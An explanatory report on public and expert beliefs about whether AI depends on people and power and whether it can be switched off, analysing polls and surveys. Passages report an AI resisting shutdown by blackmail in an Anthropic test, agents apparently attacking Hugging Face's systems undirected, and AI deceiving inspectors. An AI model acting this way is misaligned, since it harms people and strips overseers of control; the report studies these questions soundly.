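# What the public thinks AI depends on: workers, electricity and data centres

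## What AI runs on and how researchers study public beliefs about it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work usually requiring human judgement, such as writing a letter, recognising a face or deciding who gets a loan. Most people now encounter it as a chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT or Gemini that writes replies to typed or spoken requests. Pollsters mostly ask whether the public likes or fears AI. Researchers have paid much less attention to the beliefs that underlie those attitudes, about what AI is and what it needs to keep running, including whether somebody operates it, whether it could carry on by itself and whether anyone could switch it off. They have often studied these beliefs only through questions about something else.

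### What a chatbot needs

Engineers write a chatbot's code and choose the text it will learn from. A program then adjusts billions of numbers until it can use them to predict, piece by piece, how a passage continues. Engineers call this process training and the finished set of numbers a model. AI products also rely on paid human work, known as data work. Data workers label examples, write sample replies, mark the better of two answers and screen out violent material. Their ratings steer the model towards replies that users find helpful.

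AI is trained and used mainly in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. The chips inside turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so fans, chillers or circulating liquid are needed to cool them. Data centres also need technicians to replace whatever fails. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, estimates that data centres accounted for 1.5% of world electricity demand in 2025. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, that was 485 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), and the agency projects about 950 by 2030, or around 3% of world demand. Both figures cover every data centre, including those that store photographs and process bank payments, so AI itself uses less. Shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment are slowing construction,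 according to a newer IEA outlook summarised in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

A chatbot would stop working sooner without some of these things than without others. If the electricity failed and the backup supply ran out, it would stop at once. If the maintenance staff stopped work, the effects would appear more slowly, as broken parts piled up. If every labeller and rater stopped work, a chatbot already in service would keep answering, although its makers would find it harder to correct or replace. So "AI depends on people" can be true of making a system and much less true of running it for a short time.

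### Lay models and beliefs about dependence

A lay model is a non-specialist's idea of what AI is, what it needs and what it can do. People with the tool view believe that AI does only what people program or direct it to do. Those with the agent view believe that it can pursue goals and take actions that nobody directed. Those with the industry view see AI above all as a business that uses workers, electricity, water and land. A person can hold more than one of these views. For example, a resident who objects to a data centre's water use may also expect its software to act on its own one day.

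A dependence belief is the narrower belief that AI cannot run, or keep running, without people, electricity or hardware. It fits easily with the tool view and the industry view. It is also consistent with the agent view, since an AI could pursue its own goals and still need a power supply.

AI needs people now. The claim that it always will is a forecast, and whether it proves right depends on how far machines come to write code, build chips and repair equipment. The two claims are easy to confuse, but someone can consistently accept the first and reject the second.

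AI's dependence on people is only weak evidence that people can control it. An airliner depends on the crew who fuel it, but that crew cannot steer it. Dependence gives people control only if particular people can withhold what the system needs, know when they should, and are willing to do so, and nobody else supplies it instead. A company that earns money from a system, or a hospital that relies on it, may be able to switch it off but have strong reasons not to. People can also control things that don't depend on them, as when a farmer fences in cattle that could graze perfectly well without him. A respondent who agrees that AI will always need people may or may not believe that people could stop it, so pollsters have to ask about that separately.

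### How researchers find out what people believe

Closed poll questions, which come with a fixed list of replies, let pollsters measure how common an opinion is and track it over time if the wording stays the same. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, has asked adults how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. The share who feel more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The 2021 question opened with a short description of AI programs, which Pew later dropped. This change probably did not cause the rise, because concern was still at 38% in December 2022, under the new wording, and did not reach 52% until the summer of 2023.

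Closed questions limit respondents to the pollster's ideas. This problem is worst in a forced choice between two options, because someone who has never wondered whether AI could run without people will pick a side anyway. Including a middle option can change the overall impression of public opinion. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, cite a British survey in which 43% thought AI's risks and benefits were about equal, 28% saw more risks and 14% saw more benefits.

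Open-ended questions let respondents answer in their own words, and researchers then sort, or "code", the answers into themes. The answers show what comes to mind without prompting. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, asked people who rated AI's risks as high for their main reason. The most common theme was the erosion of human skills and connections, at 27%, and 17% raised people's ability to control AI. That 17% is a share of the 57% of adults who rated the risks as high, so it represents roughly 10% of all adults. The control theme is also broad. The man quoted to illustrate it wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI", which is at least as much a complaint about lawmakers as a fear of machines that escape. Someone who gave lost jobs as their main reason may also worry about control.

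Metaphors are a less direct way to study how people think AI works. Researchers ask people to complete a sentence such as "AI is like a ..." and then judge whether the answers describe a servant, a creature, a machine or something else. This method can reveal ideas that no pollster would have thought to list, but the results depend heavily on interpretation. A person who writes "genie" may mean that AI grants wishes, or that nobody can contain it once it has been released.

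In a focus group, a moderator leads perhaps eight or ten people through a discussion, and researchers can hear how they reason and where they hesitate. Some focus groups include a dial test, in which participants listen to a speech or an advertisement and turn a dial up or down as they agree or disagree. The readings show, second by second, which phrases participants agree with, but they are a poor guide to what anyone believed beforehand. The groups are also too small to estimate what percentage of a country holds a view.

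Only randomised experiments can show that one belief changes another. Researchers might give a random half of their participants a text about how many paid workers a chatbot depends on, give the other half nothing, and ask everyone whether the law should require an off switch, meaning any guaranteed way to shut a system down. Because the halves were chosen at random, a difference between their answers larger than chance would produce is an effect of the text. It is harder to tell which part of the text caused it. A passage about underpaid workers may arouse sympathy or anger at companies as well as convince readers that AI depends on workers, and the effect may fade within days.

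### Who answers, and who pays

Dreksler and colleagues define a probability sample as one in which every individual in the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Pew recruits its panel this way, by writing to randomly chosen postal addresses, and interviews some members by telephone. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. Pollsters can set quotas or weight the answers until the panel matches the census on age, sex and education, but they cannot easily correct for whatever made those people volunteer. This is a problem when studying beliefs about AI, because people who take online surveys for rewards are already comfortable using the internet.

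Random recruitment also has problems. In Pew's 2025 survey, 88% of the panel members it approached replied, but the response rate falls to 3% when Kennedy and colleagues count everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Surveys that recruit at random therefore also rely heavily on weighting, though they start from a sounder sample.

Most academic studies of AI attitudes do not use probability samples. Among the 112 studies from 2023 or earlier for which Dreksler and colleagues had sampling information, 18% used them, while 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that reported public surveys on AI. Fourteen claimed representative samples, but they used the term inconsistently, so it is not much of a guide to how people were sampled.

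A sponsor can influence a survey without altering the data, through the choice of topics, wording and headline result. Google, which sells AI products, runs a survey with the market research company Ipsos, and Ipsos (2025) introduced one edition as showing a "significant positive shift" in opinion of AI. That may well be accurate, but in the same year Ipsos reported in its own AI Monitor, a separate survey, that nervousness about AI was mostly unchanged from the year before and well above its 2022 level. Differences in recruitment can also complicate the Google survey's comparisons between countries. For one edition, Ipsos (2026) reached Americans through KnowledgePanel, which it recruits from random addresses, and people in the 20 other countries through online panels and "river sampling", which means inviting people as they browse the web. Polls by campaign groups that want AI regulated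 call for the same caution, because these groups have the opposite interest from Google's.

### A worked example: two polls of 2025

Two American results from 2025 appear to conflict. Ipsos (2025) asked about 1,000 US adults under 75 in its AI Monitor whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and they split almost evenly, 42% to 41%. Kennedy and colleagues asked Pew's question about AI in daily life and found 50% more concerned than excited and only 10% more excited than concerned. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August poll, falls between them. YouGov asked about benefits and drawbacks "for society" and offered both a middle option and "don't know".

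| Poll (US adults, 2025) | What respondents judged | Favourable | Unfavourable | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | Benefits against drawbacks of products and services using AI | 42% | 41% | 17% neither |
| YouGov | Benefits against drawbacks of AI for society | 25% | 36% | 20% equal, 19% don't know |
| Kennedy and colleagues | Feelings about the increased use of AI in daily life | 10% | 50% | 38% equally both |

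Much of the conflict comes from wording. A person can judge that a product does more good than harm and still feel uneasy about it. Ipsos also asked about feelings in the same survey, and 64% of Americans said that products and services using AI made them nervous, while 38% said that they made them excited. Those answers are much closer to Pew's. The remaining differences arise mainly because Ipsos put the two feelings in separate statements, so people could agree with both, whereas Pew asked which was stronger and let people answer "equally". People also tend to agree with agree-or-disagree statements regardless of their content, which may have raised the 42% figure.

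Respondents also differ in what they take "AI" to mean. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, put the Ipsos statement to 500 US adults on 30 October 2025 and then had an AI interviewer ask them what they had been picturing. Most had been thinking of tools like ChatGPT or Gemini, though the interviewer was itself such a tool and may have suggested that answer to a few people. Others had in mind virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some thought of AI in abstract or futuristic terms unconnected with anything they used. Asking whether AI could run without people means something different for a fitness tracker than for an imagined future machine, so a percentage that combines answers about both is hard to interpret.

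Second Raven found a larger divide based on whose benefits people had considered. Among those who considered only the effects on individuals, 62% agreed that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who considered effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. It concludes that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers, and that this explains why Ipsos and Pew got conflicting results.

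The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Nobody assigned respondents to think about society or about themselves, and people who already disliked AI may have given social reasons when the interviewer asked. The group that considered society numbered about 180, too few to be confident that its sceptics outnumbered its enthusiasts, though the gap between 62% and 31% is large enough to take seriously. The replication also failed to reproduce the even split it set out to explain, as 50% agreed overall and 20% disagreed. Even if every respondent had been thinking about society, disagreement would have been 39%, still below the 41% that Ipsos found. Something else must have differed as well, perhaps the sample or the answer options. Second Raven also has an interest in finding fault with standard polling, because it recommends AI-assisted interviews as a remedy.

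Other surveys support the more modest conclusion that people judge AI more harshly when they think about society than when they think about their own lives. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), optimists about AI's effect on their own lives outnumbered pessimists in four of six countries, while pessimists about its effect on society outnumbered optimists in three, including the United States. In a more recent Pew survey, reported in Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026), 16% of Americans expected AI to be good for society and 40% expected it to be bad, compared with 23% and 31% for their own lives. This gap is in the direction that Second Raven describes, but more respondents expected harm than good even in their own lives, which is hard to reconcile with a lead of 62% to 10%.

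## The view that AI is a machine people run and can switch off

*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) is one of the few records of the tool view in its holders' own words. The statement, from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), is a single sentence that many prominent AI researchers signed in May 2023. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polls the public about AI risk, had already estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It ran a new survey to find out why people disagreed.

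### Why people rejected the extinction warning

The researchers recruited 1,101 American adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and asked whether they agreed with the statement and why. One researcher sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and a second reviewed the work and sorted the answers again. An answer could count towards several themes. The coders went only by what a person had written, so "AI is nothing to worry about" would not count as a denial that AI could cause extinction.

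| Theme | Typical reason | Share of those who disagreed | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | War, pandemics or climate change matter more | 36% | 11% |
| Not extinction | AI will not wipe people out, though it may do other harm | 23.4% | 7% |
| Not yet | AI is not a threat at present | 21.6% | 7% |
| Control | People program AI, regulate it or can stop it | 8.8% | 3% |
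| Benefits | AI will do a lot of good | 8.8% | 3% |
| Not capable | AI lacks the intelligence, feelings or independence to do harm | 5% | 2% |
| Science fiction | The fear comes from films | 2.9% | 1% |
| Not physical | AI has no body | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The last column multiplies each share by 31.2%, the proportion of respondents who disagreed.

Most of these people did not argue that AI is controllable. Many objected to the comparison with nuclear war, and some of them might have agreed with a milder statement. Respondents younger than the median age were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43.3% against 27.8%), often with climate change in mind. Others judged AI by its current performance. One could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down text messages reliably and concluded that the danger was a long way off. Someone could believe that and still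 think a later, better machine would be hard to control.

The tool view is clearest in the comments grouped under "control". Rethink Priorities published ten of the roughly 30 comments in this group. The shortest was, in full, "AI will always rely on humans." Five other respondents cited programming. One called AI "a programmable machine", and another wrote that it "will only do as programed". One respondent offered evidence, saying that companies already filter out replies with illegal or sexual content and so "clearly can control exactly what it does". Two thought AI would be safe as long as people regulated it or handled it correctly from the start. The last admitted to not fully understanding AI and asked why "the computer running the supposed dangerous AI cannot just be shut off".

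These comments contain at least three arguments of varying strength. The argument from programming is the most common and the easiest to attack, because training can produce behaviour that nobody chose or expected. Rethink Priorities suggests that many of the comments rest on factual confusion, and some people may imagine a program that follows a script or looks up its answers. A kinder reading is that "programmed" is shorthand for everything people do to shape a system, from choosing its training text to rating its replies. If so, the respondents are right that people have a great deal of influence over AI, but that influence is far from a guarantee that AI will do only what people intend.

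Another argument is that AI has no motive to harm anyone. It appears mostly under "not capable", where one respondent thought a takeover unlikely because AIs "don't experience actual emotion". In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) defends a similar conclusion in reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had called AI an agent. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can monitor and reflect on its own conduct, and that today's machines can do none of this. Even if she is right, a system could still do damage. A chess program has no desire to win, but it will beat most people who play against it. Safety depends on whether a system's outputs reliably push towards some result, which doesn't require feelings or self-reflection.

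The question about shutting off the computer is the strongest of the three because its point holds even if AI is disobedient, badly programmed or has motives of its own. People could still shut off a machine that misbehaved in ways nobody foresaw, provided they could get to the switch. The comment that AI will always rely on humans gives the reason to expect that they could.

AI can still be dangerous under the tool view, because its effects would depend heavily on who operates it. One respondent, whose answer the researchers quote under "not extinction", called AI "a tool that can be used for harm". Another was more afraid of governments using AI against their own citizens than of AI acting alone.

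### How many people hold it

The control theme looks rare on these figures. It appeared in 8.8% of the answers from a group that made up 31.2% of the sample, which is about 2.7% of everyone who took part.

That is better read as a minimum than as an estimate. Nobody asked respondents whether people control AI, so they had to think of the point themselves and choose to include it in a brief answer. The researchers also coded only the answers of people who disagreed with the statement. Many of the other 69% may believe just as firmly that AI does what people tell it to do, and may want action on extinction risk because they distrust the people giving the instructions.

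The floor, however, applies to a broad theme of control, which includes respondents who expected AI to be safe only if somebody regulated it. They don't hold the tool view in any strict sense. The belief that AI depends on people or infrastructure is rarer still. Only one of the ten published comments says outright that AI relies on people, and none mentions electricity, chips or repairs. Rethink Priorities did not weight the sample, and half of those who disagreed were 30 or younger. It also warns that, as with most open-ended answers, people may not know why they hold an opinion and may make up a reason when asked.

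In a later survey, Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked all respondents about a version of the tool view. Their *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports responses from 2,519 American adults, who were asked in October 2025 whether generative AI systems, which produce text, images or music, "can only do what humans tell them to do". Of these adults, 41.5% agreed at least somewhat, 33.3% disagreed at least somewhat, and 25.2% neither agreed nor disagreed. The tool view is therefore far more common than the volunteered comments suggest, though only 7.4% strongly agreed and 7.8% strongly disagreed.

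The 41.5% figure may be too high because the researchers had just described generative AI to respondents as "a tool", although they had said earlier in the survey that some AI can work without human supervision. About 65% of the same respondents agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. At least 7% must therefore have agreed both that these systems only follow instructions and that the systems should be held responsible, which is hard to reconcile with a strict view of AI as a tool. Some of them may have been thinking of the companies behind the systems.

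Disagreeing with the statement is no clearer a sign that someone sees AI as an agent. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 53% said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. Someone whose chatbot has invented a court case may reject the statement because nobody told the chatbot to do that, without believing that it has goals of its own.

Other polls address the question less directly. In June 2025 the polling company Gallup asked Americans to choose between two descriptions of AI, according to BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025). 49% chose "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements", which people will learn to use for their benefit, and 49% chose a very different technology that threatens to harm them. The first description resembles the tool view, but it also includes the belief that AI will turn out well, so someone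 who sees AI as a tool controlled by bad employers has no obvious answer to choose.

Many people also seem to lack a settled view of AI. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports a poll from late October 2025 in which 61% of Americans thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents called both outcomes likely. Both could happen if a machine escaped control without being more intelligent than people, but few respondents probably had that in mind, and they more likely judged each statement separately.

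An earlier Rethink Priorities poll of 2,444 American adults, in April 2023, estimated that 67% thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, while 22% thought it was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. So at least 45% took the prospect of superior machines seriously without seeing much danger of extinction in that time. Some of them may have expected people to stay in charge. Others may have expected the machines to be friendly, or to arrive more than 50 years later, but the poll does not distinguish between these groups.

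There is little evidence on whether the public thinks AI can always be switched off. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked 815 Americans with no computing background whether people might one day be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. They published only an average that combines this item with two others, so the share who agreed is unknown. For the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 2,000 American adults took a quiz on what AI can already do. Fewer than half gave the answer the institute marked correct, which was that AI can already act to prevent its own shutdown. The rest did not necessarily believe that AI can always be switched off, because respondents who expected it to gain this ability within two or three years were also marked wrong. The institute campaigns for limits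 on advanced AI, and it is disputed how far present systems have this ability outside artificial tests.

### The argument from dependence

The respondents wrote only a sentence or two each, so their argument has to be filled in before anyone can judge it. To get from "AI will always rely on humans" to "humans can always stop it" takes four claims:

1. AI needs electricity, hardware and people.
2. The people who supply these things would notice danger in time.
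3. They would be able and willing to stop supplying them.
4. AI could not get them from anyone else.

The four claims together can be much less likely than any one of them. Someone who gave each claim a 90% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, should give all four together a chance of about 66% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). But if one claim were false, that would not show that AI must escape human control, since people can also control things that don't depend on them.

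**Whether AI needs electricity, hardware and people.** AI will always need electricity, but critics object that it may not always need people, since machines could take over their work. Defenders can reply that machines would have a lot to take over. Making advanced chips takes specialised factories, rare materials and thousands of skilled workers in several countries, and an AI that turned against those people too early would soon run short of parts. AI is therefore unlikely to do without people soon, though this doesn't show that it will always need them. Even while it does, people might go on doing the work for wages without knowing, or much caring, what the system was for.

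People can switch off a harmful AI in time only if they notice what it is doing. An electricity company can see how much power a data centre draws but not what its computers are doing with it. The operators can see more, but a system that handles millions of requests a day produces far more output than any staff could read. A system that could deceive people might also behave well whenever they inspected it. The best counterargument is that large-scale harm leaves traces. To do serious damage, an AI would have to move money, break into computers or persuade people to act, and its victims would have good reason to report it.

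An incident in July 2026 allows a partial test. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little or no supervision) attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to a technical report published in August by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them.

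So people did notice, and OpenAI, which was running the agents, did act. But it traced the attack to them nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, when Hugging Face, the victim, had already gone public. That was too late for Hugging Face, but it may not have been too late for the argument from dependence, which requires only that people notice while they can still stop the system. Nothing in the dates suggests that OpenAI had lost that ability. The incident is stronger evidence against a stronger belief that some holders of the tool view seem to have, that whoever runs an AI will know what it is doing. It is weak evidence of how often people would catch such behaviour, because attacks that nobody detects are not recorded.

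**Whether people could and would cut the supply.** An engineer who sees a problem may lack the authority to shut a system down, and the executive who has it may not believe the engineer. A capable system might also put pressure on either of them. Hou and colleagues gave some of their participants an article describing tests by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. In a simulated office, Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair to stop him from shutting it down. Anthropic designed the scenario to provoke bad behaviour, so it doesn't show what Claude would do in ordinary use, but it does show that control of the power supply is of limited use if the person who has it can be blackmailed.

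Money and habit may be stronger pressures than blackmail against switching AI off. Margaryan insists that AI is a tool but warns people not to become too dependent on it. Her worry is the loss of human autonomy, but dependence also makes a system harder to switch off, because doing so causes certain harm now to avoid a disputed harm later. Defenders of the off switch can point out that authorities sometimes halt a valuable technology when lives are at stake. In March 2019, aviation regulators worldwide grounded the Boeing 737 MAX at great cost to airlines. They acted after a second fatal crash, more than four months after the first, which suggests that people are willing to use an off switch but may want proof first. If the first AI disaster were large enough, that proof would come too late for the switch to help.

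The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that American voters would allow the most powerful AI only if people could shut it down, but this does not show whether voters would be willing to shut it down.

**Whether AI could find other suppliers.** Anyone with a copy of a trained model and suitable computers can run it, so if one company switched its copy off, copies elsewhere would be unaffected. Copies can spread without an AI escaping from a laboratory, because some companies publish their models for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards. A defender of the tool view can answer that every copy is still on a machine that somebody owns and pays for, and that the most capable systems need large numbers of specialised chips, which are expensive, scarce and hard to hide. Governments could trace most of the places where such a system could run.

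That reply is fair, but the copies don't all depend on the same people, and no single person or company can stop them all. Shutting down a widely copied system would require owners in many countries to agree, and some would profit from keeping their copies running while others switched off. The respondent who asks why the computer cannot just be shut off is probably imagining one computer, and in that case the argument is strong. It is weakest for a system that exists in many copies, earns money for the people who run it and has not yet done anything they all regard as a disaster.

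### The same division among specialists

Specialists have disagreed about the off switch for as long as computers have existed. In a BBC radio talk in 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing said that "even if we could" keep intelligent machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we should still feel greatly humbled as a species.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a more recent survey of people with experience in machine learning, the branch of computing behind modern AI. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 took part. Two-thirds were academic researchers, and most of the rest worked in industry or on AI safety. Of these specialists, 35% agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", a statement almost identical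 to the earlier respondents' question. A similar share (37%) agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, while 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

The answers fell into two clusters that closely match the tool view and the agent view. People who thought that AI could always be turned off also tended to think that it would have no goals and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Those who expected AI to have drives towards self-preservation tended to want researchers to worry about catastrophic risks. Specialists who wanted to build AI that outperforms the best human scientists "soon" agreed more with the statement about turning AI off than those who never wanted to build it, averaging 3.4 and 1.8 respectively on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

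Specialists who were familiar with "scalable oversight", a term for methods of checking and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than the people who supervise them, were less likely to agree that we can always turn AI off. Of those who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may owe more to unfamiliarity with safety research than to disagreement with it. If that were right, the member of the public who asked about shutting off the computer would be making the same mistake as many professionals for the same reason.

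The figures are too weak to support that conclusion. Only 23% of the sample, about 26 people, knew the term well, so the 15% represents roughly four people. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field carried out the study. These researchers were the most sceptical group about the switch, with an average of 1.29 against 2.93 for academics. People who already doubt that AI will stay under control may also be more likely to read about scalable oversight, in which case their doubt would explain their knowledge.

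Field's survey included a small experiment. He gave each participant one of four short texts at random, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI, then asked for their views again. Opinions barely changed, and he found no reliable difference between the texts. Reading a few pages is a weak substitute for knowing a field, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, so unfamiliarity could still matter. But the specialists who believed AI could be switched off did not abandon that view after reading the case against it. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one specialist named the belief that "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly", and another the belief that AI will eventually behave in a way that destroys humans.

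## The view that AI can act on its own and escape control

In the spring of 2026, three American research projects let people talk about AI at length instead of choosing from a list of answers. In each, some people doubted that humans controlled AI or would continue to. For Independent Center's *What Does Main Street Really Think About AI?* (2026), 15 political independents aged 19 to 42 answered five open questions on camera. Rochel, a 21-year-old from New York, had liked AI at first, but a video of a robot watching films frightened her because "we really don't know what's in control". Her biggest worry was that "we will no longer be able to control it". She expected elites to run AI and wondered what would happen if it became more intelligent than people.

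For *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), the polling firm Slingshot Strategies recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults between 23 March and 3 April, then transcribed and sorted them. When it asked how they felt about AI, it classed the largest group, 33%, as "concerned but mixed". The most common worries were a lack of regulation, lost jobs and false information. In the firm's paraphrase, a few people said without prompting that even those who build AI don't seem to feel in control of it. "A few" out of 1,087 may be fewer than one in a hundred.

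In the third project, YouGov had an AI program interview 1,184 members of its panel in late April. The first question was what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. One in five raised what YouGov calls long-term existential risk, and their comments about it were more negative than those about any of the 12 other themes. The theme covers weapons and shifts in power as well as AI escaping human control, so fewer than one in five may have talked about escape. The people who agreed to chat with an AI interviewer were also not a representative sample.

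### The case in its holders' words

None of the published remarks is a complete argument, but several fit together into one. AI companies are building systems that their own engineers cannot fully explain. The companies want to make money, and a 75-year-old woman from New Jersey told Slingshot Strategies that, as a result, "safety mechanisms would be shortcut". Current AI systems also help build the next ones. A woman over 55 told YouGov's interviewer that AI "will start writing its own code" and is "doing that even now". If a later system became more intelligent than the people checking it, they might miss its mistakes or be unable to correct them. This could happen even if AI never became conscious or hostile.

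The remark about code has some basis. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company adopted in May. But this is Anthropic's own figure, and writing code doesn't necessarily involve deciding what to build. The last step of the argument is the least certain. Company directors supervise specialists who know much more than they do, with help from auditors and rival experts, and people might use one AI to check another in the same way. It is not known whether this would work on an AI that was trying to deceive its checkers.

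Many people's main objection to this view is that it sounds like a film. That objection weakened in focus groups that Engagious (2026) ran with dial tests. In the first round, the script referred to the men who run AI companies, and participants treated warnings about future problems as conjecture. By the second round, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had become public, and the researchers told participants about that instead. Most had not heard of it, many were horrified, and the warnings no longer seemed implausible to them. The two rounds were held weeks apart and used different scripts, so this was not a proper experiment. The incident is good evidence that AI can take harmful actions that nobody directed, but not that it can escape permanently.

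### Three versions of the view

People who say that AI is out of control may mean at least three things: that AI has, or will develop, aims of its own; that nobody fully understands it, including the people who make it; or that companies and governments could stop it but won't. Only the first is the agent view in the strict sense.

| Remark | Speaker | Version it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions *Terminator* and *I, Robot* | Thomas, 42, Ohio | Aims of its own |
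| AI "will start writing its own code" | Woman over 55 | Aims of its own, perhaps |
| "we really don't know what's in control" | Rochel, 21, New York | Nobody understands it |
| Even the builders don't seem to feel in control (paraphrase) | A few of those who spoke to Slingshot Strategies | Nobody understands it |
| "Just because they can with AI doesn't mean they should" | Man, 41, Colorado | Powerful people won't stop it |
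| "the people in power naturally would manipulate it" | Hillary, 32, Tennessee | Powerful people won't stop it |

The idea that AI has its own aims is the hardest version of this view to find in these answers, and nobody in the table says that AI wants anything. The closest anyone comes is mentioning two films about machines that turn on people, though Thomas's stated complaints are that he can no longer tell real videos from fake ones and that AI might take every job. None of the speakers claims that AI could do without people or electricity. They worry about who or what directs AI and don't mention its power supply.

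The belief that nobody fully understands AI has the firmest factual basis. Engineers can look at the billions of numbers in a trained model, but they often cannot tell why the model gave a particular answer. That alone doesn't put a system beyond control. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts in the body, and patients could always stop taking it. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to AI, because aspirin stayed the same, whereas companies replace their models every few months and each new one can behave in unfamiliar ways.

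Someone who sees AI as a tool can also believe, without contradiction, that powerful people won't stop it, because that belief is about people rather than machines. Hillary holds both views. She runs several businesses with AI's help and is hopeful about its future, but she thinks that those in power will shape its algorithms to serve their own interests. *Americans want to feel in control of AI* (2026), a pollster's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that young Americans in focus groups had a related worry, that AI was shifting power.

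This belief predates ChatGPT. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 British adults, and about 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. One explained that "companies will go ahead regardless of what the individual thinks". Another wrote "that shit's out of the bottle now", which makes the slightly different point that nobody can stop AI even if they want to. Slingshot Strategies found the same resignation in 2026 among a small share of people talking about job losses.

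Someone who wants AI shut down does not necessarily expect it to escape control. Two of the 15 people interviewed for Independent Center wanted AI heavily restricted or shut down. One, Rochel, feared losing control of it. The other, Sofi, aged 30, worried about people's self-control and hoped "that we know how to stop ourselves from using it too much".

### How many people expect to lose control

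The most direct American figure still comes from an October 2025 YouGov poll, in which 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. YouGov interviewed 1,770 adults, according to Android Central. Some of the 63% also expected AI never to surpass human intelligence, so they cannot have held the first view very firmly.

A later poll by YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens about several related possibilities between 31 March and 2 April.

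| What YouGov asked | Yes, likely or concerned | No, unlikely or unconcerned | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI eventually become more intelligent than people? | 54% | 27% | 19% |
| Will some AI systems eventually develop consciousness? | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Are you concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race? | 45% | 38% | 18% |
| Are you concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making? | 80% | 10% | 10% |

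The first two rows count people who think it has already happened (10% and 7%) among those who answered yes.

The 80% figure is the largest, but it is a poor measure of the agent view because human oversight declines whenever a bank or a hospital lets software decide without checking the result, even if the software is unsophisticated. People can also be concerned about something they think is unlikely, so the 45% who are concerned about human extinction include some who find even a small chance of it alarming.

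These questions get much higher numbers than open ones. In the YouGov interviews, at most about 20% raised AI's escape under the existential-risk theme, and in Pew's 2025 open-ended question, only about 10% of all adults gave control as their main reason for rating AI's risks as high. Both results can be right, because many people find loss of control plausible when a pollster describes it but seldom think about it otherwise. The share of people with a settled belief that AI will get out of control is therefore probably between 10% and 63%.

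German data help distinguish between versions of this view. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them based in Germany, what AI would be like in ten years. Participants rated each statement on a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen", and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. The figures below are average ratings, not percentages of people.

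| In ten years, AI ... | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| can recreate itself | +21.2 | +12.0 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18.1 | −24.2 |
| is more intelligent than humans | +17.6 | −5.9 |
| has its own consciousness | −10.7 | −51.7 |
| considers humans as a threat | −11.6 | −46.7 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 |

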